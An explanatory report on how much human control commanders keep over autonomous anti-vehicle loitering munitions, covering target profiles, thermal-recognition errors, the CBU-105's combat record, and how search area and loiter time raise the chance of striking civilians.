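# Human control over autonomous loitering munitions used against vehicles

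## What anti-vehicle loitering munitions are and where people decide

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can circle over an area for minutes or hours to search for a target. It has a built-in warhead and destroys itself on impact. The first generation, from the 1980s and early 1990s, attacked air-defence radars, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 such weapons. Later models also attack people and armoured vehicles. An anti-vehicle type may look for a tank by its thermal signature, the pattern of heat that an infrared sensor detects against the background.

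Bode and Watts report in a shorter article that most makers say a human operator must authorise each strike. Some munitions can strike without that approval. The weapon then identifies and selects the target, which makes the strike an autonomous engagement. States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the American military bases its categories mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Department of Defense sets out those categories in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, so the categories may change.

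### Why armies want them

A tank may drive off after a scout spots it. A bomb aimed at its old coordinates would then miss, but a munition that can search may still find it. Bode and Watts point out that the smaller models are also cheap enough for an infantry platoon to have its own means of striking from the air. The operator works from a distance, so no crew has to come within range of the tank's gun.

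The other reason is radio jamming, which can make a remotely flown weapon useless by cutting the link between operator and drone. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the ability to keep operating where communications fail as a general advantage of autonomy. But only a munition that can attack without an operator's approval has this advantage, because jamming would also block the approval. An army that wants a weapon immune to jamming must therefore accept that its own operators cannot call it back, at least while the jamming lasts.

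### One mission from planning to strike

Suppose that a commander has a report of enemy tanks entering a wooded valley this morning, and that nobody has seen them since.

The staff plan the mission around three settings. The target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. Engineers write the profiles long before the mission, and the staff choose from the profiles the weapon offers. The search area is the ground where the munition may look for and strike targets. The loiter time is how long it may search before it must strike, return or disable itself. At this stage the staff have maps of the valley, a report some hours old, and whatever information exists about farms, traffic and friendly troops, but they do not know where any particular tank is.

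The commander then authorises or refuses the launch and answers for that decision. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, lists what the commander needs to know: how the system can be expected to perform, the doctrine for its use, the intended target, the environment, and the context, including whether civilians are present. The law of war also imposes duties on whoever makes this decision. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and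 to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. Work holds that people bear these duties and cannot hand them to a machine.

An operator launches the munition. After that, the commander's information about the valley grows out of date unless new reports come in or the munition sends back video. The munition flies to the area along a preset route or by satellite navigation and begins its search pattern. If it has a working radio link, the operator may be able to redirect it. Without one, no person decides anything during this stage, which may be the longest of the mission.

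When the sensor picks up an object, the software compares the readings with the target profile. If they fit, the object is a match. Scharre and Horowitz deliberately reserve the word "decision" for people, which is sensible because a match establishes only that the readings fit. A match is false if the commander did not intend to strike the object or cannot lawfully strike it. For example, the object may be a civilian lorry whose heat resembles a military vehicle's.

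Israel Aerospace Industries makes two loitering munitions, the Harop and the Harpy, that differ in how much control the operator has during the mission. The company presents the Harop as a weapon under an operator's control. According to Bode and Watts, its operator can choose the area, change the flight path, inspect the target on video before authorising the attack, and break off the attack if something changes on the ground. The same munition can then try again. The older Harpy looks for radar emissions and can dive on a matching signal without direct human supervision. The person who launched it knows what type of radar it will attack and in what area, but may learn which radar it attacked only afterwards, if at all.

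The munition may also find no target. Operators can recover some models, while others self-destruct or crash. The 2012 American directive, which Work quotes, required weapons to be designed to end an engagement or seek further operator input if they could not complete it within the time the commander and operator intended.

### Approve, veto or neither

The missions above differ in what the operator has to do once the munition has a match, and there are three arrangements.

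The operator may have to approve each strike, in which case the munition sends a picture or a target report and waits for approval before attacking. The operator may instead have only a veto, often for a limited time, and the strike goes ahead unless the operator uses it. If nobody can intervene after launch, the decision to launch is the last one a person makes.

Specialists describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they define these terms differently. For Scharre and Horowitz, a person is in the loop if they have decided on the specific target, and on the loop if the weapon selects the target while people can watch and halt the attack. Bode and Watts use a table based on an earlier scheme, in which an operator who approves a target found by the system is only on the loop, but the manufacturers they survey advertise the same arrangement as "human-in-the-loop". It is therefore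 more useful to find out what the munition does if the operator does not respond than to rely on the label in a brochure.

If the radio link breaks, a munition that needs an operator's approval will not strike, but one that attacks unless an operator vetoes it can continue without supervision if its makers have not programmed it to break off.

Armies have long used human vetoes in air defence. By 2015, at least 30 countries had systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets on their own while operators watch. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operators may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, but they can still shut the system down before the next one. A single loitering munition attacks only once, so a late veto cannot prevent any harm.

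Work argues in the CNAS paper against making human approval or veto compulsory. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each of which attacks a vehicle within seconds. An army would need 40 operators to supervise them all. He warns that such a rule could drive commanders back to unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. His argument is hard to dispute for a weapon that searches for seconds, but much less convincing for a munition that searches for half an hour, because a person then has time to look at a picture. Work himself also rates the risk of unintended strikes as higher for weapons that select targets nobody has designated.

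### A kind of object, in a place and for a period

Many guided missiles also fly without an operator, and nobody can recall them, but they leave more of the choice of target to the person who fires. A fighter pilot who launches a homing missile at a distant aircraft knows which aircraft it is meant for, even if the pilot sees it only as a mark on a radar screen. Some missiles switch on their seekers only near the end of the flight and will home in on any suitable target in view. So pilots time and direct the shot to ensure that only the intended aircraft will be in front of the seeker when it switches on.

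A commander who launches an autonomous loitering munition authorises strikes on a kind of object within a set area and period. Nobody knows at launch which tank the munition will hit, exactly where the strike will happen, or who will be nearby.

Scharre and Horowitz write that a loitering munition differs from a missile in its freedom to roam in time and space, though its sensor and software may be no more sophisticated. They compare two anti-radar weapons, the American HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Anyone who fires it without a particular radar in mind will most likely waste it. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long.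 That figure assumes top speed throughout, and Bode and Watts report that the maker advertises an endurance of nine hours.

Some critics reject the distinction because a homing missile's seeker also selects what the missile hits. Scharre and Horowitz answer that, by this reasoning, autonomous weapons have existed since the acoustic torpedoes of the Second World War, and the debate would be about nothing new. Their answer is fair, within limits, and fits how armies use the two kinds of weapon. But how long and how widely a weapon searches are matters of degree. Some weapons fall between a seeker that looks at one aircraft and a munition that searches a valley, and for these it is hard to say whether a person has chosen the target.

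### How the weapons developed

A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases warheads which briefly scan the ground below them for a vehicle and fire at it. The American CBU-105, a bomb which carries 40 warheads, entered service in 1999, and US forces used it in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Work's CNAS paper, a single bomb optimally covers an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. The person who drops it selects the group of vehicles, and each warhead selects a vehicle within the group. The Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. Scharre and Horowitz agree with this classification because the bomb cannot loiter or search over several kilometres, so it is useless to anyone who does not already know where the tanks are.

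Radar-seeking loitering munitions such as the Harpy removed that limit on the search, but their targets were easier to recognise. A working radar emits a signal, and the weapon needs only to compare the signal's frequency. The United States experimented with its own radar-seeker, Tacit Rainbow, but never deployed it. In the early 1980s it did field the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s.

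The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was the attempt to combine wide-area search with attacks on ground vehicles. American designers began work on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which mobile missile launchers fired and then drove off to hide. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998), a call for bids from industry, stated the aim as "autonomous broad area search" for the whole range of mobile ground targets. The munition used a laser radar instead of a heat sensor but posed the same problem for a commander.

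Work puts the munition's search area at 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), roughly 2,300 times the area the sensor-fused bomb covers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 33 square nautical miles (about 113 square kilometres), with up to 30 minutes of powered flight. The figures may describe different missions, since the munition could search more ground if it had a shorter flight to the area and arrived with more fuel. On either figure, the commander would have had to answer for any attack on a vehicle within an area the size of a city.

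LOCAAS passed its tests, but the United States never fielded it. Work explains that the Pentagon's leaders thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions, though he gives no estimate of that risk. He adds that a data link would have let an operator step in, but would have increased the cost and created new vulnerabilities. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later tested a LOCAAS with a data link. In October 2005 it flew the weapon more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes with an operator in the loop and redirected it in flight, according to the company's announcement in SpaceWar, *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests LowCost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, describes the same development in Israel, where the Harop followed the Harpy and a person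 again chose the target.

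## How a thermal search recognises a vehicle and how it errs

Work gives no figure for the risk of unintended strikes that kept LOCAAS out of service, and estimating it has to start with the sensor. A munition that searches for tanks by their heat receives infrared radiation, converts it into an image of warmer and cooler patches, and compares some of those patches with a stored description. Each step loses information, and most of the weapon's mistakes begin with that loss.

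### From heat to a match

Every object gives off infrared radiation. The amount depends on its temperature and its surface, so two equally warm objects can look different to a sensor. A vehicle that has been driving has a hot engine and exhaust, warm wheels or tracks, and a body that may have warmed in the sun or cooled overnight. The air absorbs or scatters some of the radiation before it reaches the sensor, especially in fog or heavy rain. The sensor turns the rest into an image in which brightness represents the strength of the radiation.

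A vehicle shows up in a thermal image only if it differs from its surroundings, a difference engineers call contrast. A running engine stands out against cool grass but much less against rock that has been in the sun since morning. Jenzen-Jones (2021) writes in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services, that the infrared sensors in many sensor-fused munitions use contrast to separate the target from the background and from other objects.

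Software then processes the image in two stages. Detection finds an object and its position, and classification assigns the object to a class such as "car" or "tracked vehicle". *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition in thermal images for defence, makes the same distinction. Classification software usually gives its answer with a score for how closely the readings resemble the examples that the designers used. The chance that the object is an enemy tank also depends on which other vehicles are in the area, about which the software has no information, but people easily mistake the score for that chance.

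In the last step, the weapon compares its sensor data with the target profile. Richard Moyes gives the fullest account of this step in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. In his terms, a gunner applies force to a "where and when", whereas a weapon with a target profile applies it to a "what", meaning any object that matches the profile.

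Landmines are Moyes's simplest example. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but its target profile may be only "a weight above 10 kilograms", which other people, animals and vehicles also meet. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms reacts to fewer things, though a farmer's cart may still set it off. Moyes concludes that a profile only ever approximates what its designers intended. The approximation is close if a weapon stores the sounds of individual enemy ships, because few other objects will match them. A profile based on the heat and outline of armoured vehicles is looser, because many engines are hot and many vehicles are box-shaped.

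Designers can tighten a profile by including an object's shape as well as its heat. Jenzen-Jones reports that some newer sensor-fused munitions check both and ignore an object if either falls outside the profile, but that older types still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Not every army wants a tight profile. Some of these munitions are meant for a wider range of targets, including unarmoured vehicles and people, so a lorry that would be a false match for one weapon is an intended target for another.

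### What heat and shape leave out

Under the law of war, whether an attacker may strike a vehicle depends on its status and how people are using it, but the sensor measures heat and shape. In a tank battle, heat and shape usually indicate a lawful target, since an enemy tank with its engine running is hot and tank-shaped. In other situations common in any ground war, they do not reliably indicate whether a vehicle is lawful to attack.

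A tractor or a bus in the wooded valley from the earlier example has a large hot engine. Moyes points out that if a weapon's profile covers the heat of vehicle engines in general, a commander who uses it against armour among mixed traffic could cause serious civilian harm without any fault in the weapon. A better profile would exclude the bus by its outline. But a bus that enemy troops have taken over and are riding to the front is a military objective, and it may give the sensor the same readings as a civilian bus, so the better profile would exclude it too.

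A burning wreck is very hot and may keep the vehicle's outline. A strict profile might reject it because the heat is in the wrong places, but a crude one might not. If the munition strikes, it destroys nothing of military value and may kill people pulling out the wounded.

Decoys are among the least harmful false matches. An army builds a decoy to resemble a tank, so the comparison works as intended when it reports a match. The match is still false because the commander wanted to hit a tank, but the attack is normally lawful and the result is a wasted munition. A single error rate can therefore combine wasted munitions with civilian deaths, and a commander given only that rate cannot weigh the risk to civilians.

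The software can correctly identify an abandoned tank as a tank. The tank may even still be a lawful target, for instance if the enemy could recover and reuse it. But its crew left days ago, and the people near it now may be villagers looking for scrap or children climbing on it. They may appear in the thermal image as a few small warm shapes around the hull, but a profile for armoured vehicles does not account for them.

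Surrender is even harder for a thermal search to recognise. Suppose a crew has stopped, climbed out and raised their hands. The law protects people who have clearly surrendered, and a soldier with binoculars could see that this crew had. But the tank's heat and shape are the same as a minute earlier, when the crew was fighting. Making the search better at telling tanks from tractors would not help, because it would still correctly identify the vehicle as a tank.

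Armoured ambulances raise the same difficulty, since armies often build them on the hull of a troop carrier. The red cross on the side is marked by colour, which thermal images do not contain. *VC-FeS* (Ginige, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2026), a paper on identifying vehicles by heat, notes this absence of colour. Participants in the international talks on autonomous weapons have repeatedly suggested adding a second profile that would stop the weapon from attacking when it detects an ambulance or another protected object.

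Moyes objects that the second profile would have misses and false matches of its own, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not equally visible in all conditions. Moyes also objects that the profile would protect only what a sensor can identify, whereas the law requires an attacker to presume that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. Civilians would in effect have to make themselves recognisable to the machine. Moyes adds that commanders who trusted the safeguard might launch in places they know too little about.

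These are strong reasons not to rely on such a safeguard but weaker reasons not to build one, because an exclusion that sometimes spares an ambulance does no harm if the commander plans as though it did not exist. Moyes comes close to this view. He suggests that operators should not count on these profiles when they estimate civilian harm. He is less worried about a ship's missile defence, which operates in simpler surroundings and stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

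The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also stresses that the user of a weapon with a generalised target profile cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit. The user of an anti-vehicle munition does know what kind of readings will trigger a strike, but this is less help in predicting what will be hit when many other things in the search area produce similar readings.

### Weather, time of day and unfamiliar ground

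Thermal contrast changes through the day because roads, walls and rocks warm in the sun and cool after sunset at different speeds. Around dawn and dusk, an object and the ground beside it may reach the same temperature, so the object's outline fades for a while and then returns with light and dark reversed. Rain also reduces contrast by evening out the temperatures of exposed surfaces. A vehicle that has stood in the shade for hours may show little more than its shape, but after a long drive its engine and wheels appear bright.

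The viewing angle also changes which parts of a vehicle the sensor sees. From above, it sees the roof and perhaps the warm cover over the engine, while from the side it sees wheels or tracks. *YOLOatr* lists weather, time of day, surrounding clutter, sensor calibration and viewpoint as causes of large variation in infrared data, and explains that viewpoint makes members of one class look less alike. The same lorry can look like two different vehicles at noon and at midnight. Ginige and colleagues note the opposite problem, that different vehicles of one category look too similar when an image has no colour and little surface texture.

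Ginige and colleagues tested software that finds the same vehicle again among thermal images, a task called re-identification. The software adapts its comparison to the side from which the camera saw the vehicle and compares matching parts of the body. They report that it scored 19.7% better than the best earlier methods on an existing collection of vehicle images, and 12.8% better on their own thermal images of ships. The score, mean average precision, rises when the software ranks the right images above the wrong ones. Gains of that size suggest that changes of viewpoint considerably weakened the older methods, although the new method changed more than one thing at once. The test did not measure how often software mistakes a bus for a tank.

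Detection software can also err when the images it meets in use differ from those it learned on, a problem researchers call domain shift. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a study of vehicle detection from drones, reviews the available collections of aerial infrared images, which cover towns and countryside, different hours, altitudes and weather, and different sensors. It finds substantial shifts both between collections and within individual ones. One collection shows the effect of a change of place and time, and another presents changes in weather and light in stages. Good performance in one setting is therefore hard to carry over to another. Software that scores well on images from a European training ground in summer may do much worse in a dry valley in winter, and the first score can't be used to predict how much worse.

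Complex scenery can be hard to make out in thermal images. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) tests a new imaging method on a large set of field scenes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In ordinary thermal images, the complex scenes were blurry and almost indistinguishable, both by day and by night. The new method recovered much of the texture of roads, water and trees, so today's blur may not be permanent. For these scenes, the study provides representative pictures but no error rate for vehicles. According to the study, an older approach that identifies materials from a library measured in advance fails outdoors because nature has more materials, surfaces and reflections than any library can hold.

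These studies examine software and image collections, and none tests a munition in flight. They show that conditions greatly affect recognition, but a commander would also want to know how often a particular weapon will match something it should not over particular ground at a particular hour, and could not learn that from them.

An army could measure that, but it would have to test the weapon on other objects, such as tractors, as well as on armoured vehicles. Moyes describes a tempting shortcut in which testers show the weapon only armoured vehicles, find that it recognises them, and tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles. He adds that when software is trained on examples, as much image recognition software now is, people may be unable to find out which features trigger a match, and the objects that trigger a false match may look nothing like a tank to a person. A commander who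 inspected every vehicle in a village might therefore still be unable to predict which ones the weapon would attack.

### Missed tanks and false matches

Designers must choose how closely an object has to fit before the weapon treats it as a match. If they require a close fit, the munition will fail to recognise tanks that are muddy, half hidden behind trees or seen from an unusual angle. If they accept a looser fit, it will recognise more tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks. Moyes similarly notes that narrow profiles miss intended targets, while cruder ones need stricter control over where the weapon operates. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors together, but for any given weapon, reducing one generally increases the other.

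Armies have reasons besides the law to avoid false matches. Jenzen-Jones writes that they also use profiles to save expensive munitions for the most valuable targets. But a commander whose position is about to be overrun may prefer a looser setting that misses no tanks, which puts other people on the road at greater risk.

To illustrate how much the surroundings matter, suppose that a weapon recognises 80% of the tanks it examines and mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it rejects 99.5% of civilian vehicles.

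Suppose first that the search area contains 4 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, and that the weapon examines each once. On average, it would make 4 × 0.80 = 3.2 correct matches and 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 wrong ones, so about 0.6% of all matches (0.02 out of 3.22) would be wrong.

If the same 4 tanks are among 400 civilian vehicles, the correct matches remain at 3.2, but the wrong ones rise to 400 × 0.005 = 2. About 38% of the matches (2 out of 5.2) are then wrong, even though only the number of civilian vehicles has changed.

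These figures are averages over many searches, but a single loitering munition strikes once, at the first match it meets. If it comes across the vehicles in random order, the chance that this strike is wrong is slightly lower, at about 35%. The chance is this high even though the weapon's error rate seemed negligible.

A stricter profile would reduce wrong matches but miss more tanks. Suppose it recognises only 60% of tanks and wrongly matches 0.1% of civilian vehicles. Among the 4 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, the weapon would on average make 2.4 correct matches and 0.4 wrong ones, so about 14% of its matches would be wrong. It would miss an average of 1.6 tanks instead of 0.8. Whether that is better depends on what the tanks are about to do and who is driving the other vehicles, so engineers cannot settle it in advance.

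The worst case is that the report was out of date and the tanks have left. With the original settings, the weapon still produces 2 matches on average among the 400 vehicles, all of them false. The chance of at least one false match is about 87%. A larger area or a longer flight can bring more vehicles in front of the sensor, which is why those two settings matter so much to the commander.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than in the example. If one model of lorry happens to fit the profile, every lorry of that model may fit it. An average error rate of 0.5% could then mean almost no errors in one district and many in another, where the local haulage firm owns thirty of those lorries. Article 36 says that, for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on the number of civilian vehicles in the area. A commander cannot estimate the risk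 from the weapon's error rate without also knowing how much traffic there is.

### The CBU-105 in Iraq and Yemen

The combat record of a different weapon, the CBU-105 sensor-fused bomb, offers some evidence about recognition in the field. Its warheads also attack whatever fits their target profile, but they search for only seconds, so the record shows very little about long searches.

American aircraft used 88 of these bombs, with 3,520 warheads, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to US Air Force figures in Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Used in the Air War*. Space Daily, citing a US Central Command statement, reported that B-52 bombers dropped six of them in central Iraq to stop a tank column moving towards coalition troops. The most favourable account comes from John Knight, an American air controller who called for 16 CBU-105s during the advance on Kirkuk that April. The targets were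 armoured vehicles, guns, support vehicles and soldiers along a four-kilometre ridge. Knight said afterwards that the bombs destroyed more enemy vehicles within five minutes than 16 satellite-guided or unguided bombs could have done.

Jenzen-Jones took Knight's account from a publication by Textron, the manufacturer. There is no particular reason to doubt that the attack succeeded, but it was an easy test of recognition. Everything along the ridge was apparently an enemy target, including the unarmoured vehicles, so a warhead that picked the wrong kind of vehicle would still have hit the enemy. The two attacks account for 22 of the 88 bombs. To calculate a false-match rate, an investigator would need to know how many vehicles of each kind the warheads passed over and what each warhead fired at.

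Sean Sutton of the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, said his mine-clearing teams in northern Iraq found these warheads only in fields, unexploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Data Slowing Cluster Bomb Cleanup*. When he joked to US Marines that the warheads did not seem to have worked very well, the Marines replied that they did "in the right place". Both could be right, because clearance teams look for warheads that failed, and one that hit a tank leaves them nothing to clear.

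The next known use was in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began a war against Houthi forces in March 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) counted at least six airstrikes with CBU-105s by February 2016. None of the attacks it documented involved armoured vehicles, and it knew of none damaged or destroyed at any of the sites. A Textron spokesman had said the weapon was made to target armoured vehicles. The Saudi military admitted to only one use, against vehicles in April 2015.

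The warheads may have mistaken other things for armour, but the evidence does not establish this. If no armoured vehicle was there, a warhead that found no match worked as designed and should then have destroyed itself in the air, where the explosion could still hurt people below. The fault would then lie with whoever chose to drop the bomb there, and even a perfect profile would not have prevented the harm.

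The attack on the port of al-Hayma on 12 December 2015 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Residents told Human Rights Watch that they saw about 20 parachutes descend on the port, followed by a second group of the same size, and that the wind carried some of them towards a fishing village 1.5 kilometres away. Munitions exploded at several houses, wounding a 15-year-old boy, a four-year-old girl and her mother, whose lower right leg had to be amputated. Two witnesses thought that a weapon had followed them. Human Rights Watch rejects this because the warheads cannot detect people. It explains that they fly off in all directions when released. Wind is the most likely reason the munitions were over the village, but nobody can tell from the remains whether any of them then identified something warm among the houses as a target.

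The attack on Al-Amar, in the north, bears more closely on ordinary traffic. It took place on 27 April 2015, a market day, and hundreds of people fled when they saw the parachutes, leaving their cars and livestock behind. Human Rights Watch investigators who visited in May found six small craters in the asphalt near the main road, of the kind these warheads make. The warheads may have fired at something on the road or gone off there for another reason. Neither of the organisation's accounts of the attack mentions a car hit by a warhead. The casualties are also uncertain. One resident had heard of two wounded, one of them a fighter, while hospital staff in Saada spoke of three wounded civilians.

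Warheads that exploded late or not at all are much better documented than errors of recognition. In al-Amar, a resident heard about 15 small explosions over two hours and about 20 more the next day, although the weapon should finish its attack in seconds. After the attack in Amran in February 2016, factory workers photographed three canisters with a total of eight warheads still attached. Those eight were never released to search for a target, so they provide no evidence about whether the weapon can tell a tank from a house.

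The reported numbers of duds, or munitions that fail to explode, are at odds with the official claim. A 2005 Human Rights Watch table gives failure rates of 2.7% for one version of the CBU-105 and 0.8% for an improved one, and American export rules allowed no more than 1%. At Sanhan, near the Yemeni capital, a guard reported at least 20 unexploded warheads after an attack on 21 May 2015. A photographer later saw at least 11 canisters there, enough for 44 warheads. At a 1% failure rate, 44 warheads should leave fewer than one dud on average. The definition may explain part of the gap, because the export rule counted only failures after arming, and Jenzen-Jones explains that a warhead cannot arm unless its canister has worked. The rule therefore left out warheads that never armed, although villagers can still find them.

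In August 2015, several people in the area between Amran and Hajjah in Yemen told researchers they had heard of cluster munitions hitting a military truck with a family inside. A local news outlet had reported a similar incident. This is hearsay, and Human Rights Watch says only that the coalition may have used CBU-105s there. If the accounts are accurate, the warhead may have correctly recognised a military vehicle and still killed or injured the civilians using it.

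Both main sources on this record have a stake in it, since Textron sold the weapon and Human Rights Watch chairs the international coalition that campaigns against cluster munitions. Photographs, remains and witnesses provide good support for Human Rights Watch's case that the bombs harmed civilians and failed too often. It has little evidence of what the warheads recognised, because an impact site does not preserve what a sensor measured. More combat evidence is unlikely to come from the United States, which has used cluster munitions in combat only once since 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

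### Machines and tired soldiers

Defenders of machine recognition can accept all of this and still point out that soldiers also misidentify vehicles. A gunner who has been awake for thirty hours, is afraid of being shot first and has two seconds to look at a blurred image will make mistakes. Software applies the same threshold however long it has been running, and an expendable munition has no crew to protect, so its designers can have it hold off in doubtful cases. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in March 2019, the British government made the broader claim that new technology could make military decisions more accurate and allow smaller, more precise weapons.

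The argument is plausible for sorting vehicles by type. It is much weaker for the surrendering crew and the ambulance, because a tired soldier may at least notice raised hands, and a vehicle profile contains nothing about them. A fault in a profile is also present in every munition that carries it, while an exhausted gunner's mistake is limited to that gunner. The army could often fly the same munition with an operator who looks at the picture before the strike, so the machine's supporters also need to show that it does better than that operator.

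A fair trial could settle much of this. It would test rested soldiers, tired soldiers, software alone and operators working with the software on the same thermal recordings. The recordings would have to come from places and seasons that the designers had not used, and contain many more civilian vehicles than tanks, as most roads do. They should include wrecks, ambulances and surrenders, for which the correct answer is to hold fire. The testers would count missed tanks and false matches separately, and record what each false match was, so that decoys and buses were not counted together.

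Such a trial would have to be large. If software examines 600 different civilian vehicles without a false match, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate under those conditions is below about 0.5%, the figure in the invented example. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 vehicles and no errors. Six hundred pictures of the same lorry would not be enough, and a trial held on dry summer days would have to be repeated in winter.

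## How search area and loiter time affect a commander's judgement of risk

A commander could learn from a trial of that size how often the weapon mistakes a lorry for a tank, but not how many lorries it will examine on a given mission. That number depends on the traffic and on the search area and loiter time, which the commander approves. The following calculation uses illustrative traffic figures and error rates to show how the risk grows with search area and loiter time. It does not estimate the risk for any real weapon.

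### From area and time to the chance of a wrong strike

Some civilian vehicles are already in the search area when the munition arrives. Their number is the area, A, multiplied by the number of vehicles per square kilometre, ρ (the Greek letter rho). Others drive in during the search. If a vehicles arrive per square kilometre per hour and the search lasts T hours, each square kilometre receives another aT. The munition therefore encounters N civilian vehicles in all:

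N = A(ρ + aT)

If the weapon mistakes a fraction f of them for tanks, the expected number of false matches is

E = fN

This is an average over many missions, and a single mission may produce no false match at all. For that to happen, the weapon must get every vehicle right. The chance is 1 − f for one vehicle and (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times for all of them. For small f this is almost exactly e^(−E), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

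P = 1 − e^(−E)

Suppose the tanks have left the area unnoticed. Each square kilometre has 2 civilian vehicles, with 1 more arriving every hour, and the weapon misidentifies 0.5% of civilian vehicles as tanks. A single loitering munition attacks the first match it meets, so with no tank present, P, the chance of at least one false match, is also the chance that the mission ends in a wrong strike.

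| Search area | Loiter time | Civilian vehicles encountered (N) | Expected false matches (E) | Chance of at least one (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 6 minutes | 2.1 | 0.0105 | about 1% |
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 25 | 0.125 | about 12% |
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 400 | 2 | about 86% |

The two-hour mission involves 100 × (2 + 1 × 2) = 400 vehicles. The expected number of false matches is 400 × 0.005 = 2, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The weapon's error rate is the same in all three missions.

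In this quiet countryside, area matters far more than time. Extending the six-minute search of 1 square kilometre to two hours raises the risk only from 1% to 2%, but expanding it to 100 square kilometres raises the risk to 65%. Time matters more along a main road. If one vehicle a minute enters the square kilometre, the risk is about 4% for a six-minute search and 46% for a two-hour one. A small area can still be risky if it holds many vehicles. A six-minute search of a square kilometre of town, with 200 vehicles in it and 100 more arriving every hour, has the same 65% risk.

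The areas in the table are plausible. Work put the LOCAAS search area at about 160 square kilometres, and FAS put its powered flight time at up to 30 minutes. With the illustrative traffic and error rate, such a mission would also encounter 400 civilian vehicles and carry a risk of 86%. With the smaller FAS figure of 113 square kilometres, the risk would be 76%. The CBU-105 covers about 0.07 square kilometres in seconds, and its risk would be about 0.07%. These percentages are not estimates for the real weapons, which may have had very different error rates. But they show how the Pentagon's leaders could accept the CBU-105 and refuse LOCAAS even if both recognised vehicles equally well.

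Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper on how states should review new weapons, suggests that a weapon with broad target profiles might need tighter limits on area and time than one with narrow profiles. By the formula, if a broader profile raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the search area for the half-hour mission has to shrink from 10 square kilometres to 2.5 to keep the risk at 12%. Shortening the flight instead would not be enough, because the 20 vehicles already in the 10 square kilometres would produce a risk of 33% even if the search took no time.

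### Repeated scans and shared errors

In the formula, the munition scans every vehicle exactly once. In practice, a slow munition over a large area will miss some vehicles, perhaps including a car that enters and leaves within ten minutes. Over a small area, it may scan the same parked lorry several times from different angles, and each pass could produce a false match. If the weapon's errors on five passes were independent, the chance of mistaking that lorry for a tank at least once would be about 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for one pass. A longer search can therefore add risk even if no new vehicles enter the area.

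The effect of a larger area on risk also depends on how much of it the munition can scan. Suppose that it can cover only 10 square kilometres in half an hour. If the commander authorises 100 square kilometres instead of 10, the munition will still encounter about 25 civilian vehicles, and the risk will stay at about 12%. But the strike could now happen anywhere in the larger area, so the commander has to know about the farms, clinics and friendly patrols on ten times as much ground, although the munition will fly over only a tenth of it. The 86% in the table applies only to a munition that covers all 100 square kilometres.

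The formula also assumes that errors on different vehicles are independent, although they often have a common cause. Suppose that the weapon makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, after heavy rain, it mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Its average error rate is still 0.5%, but the average risk of a false match on the two-hour mission falls from 86% to about 10%. All of that risk falls on the rainy day, when a false match is practically certain. A commander who does not know that rain causes the errors cannot tell which kind of day it is. A second or third launch on the rainy day is likely to repeat the mistake.

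### How far off the estimate may be

A commander would rarely have exact values for the formula. Suppose the staff know only that there are between 1 and 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and that the weapon mistakes between 0.1% and 2% of them for tanks. If they still assume one arrival per square kilometre per hour, the risk is between about 0.1% and 8% for the six-minute mission, between 1.5% and 59% for the half-hour mission, and between 26% and nearly 100% for the two-hour mission.

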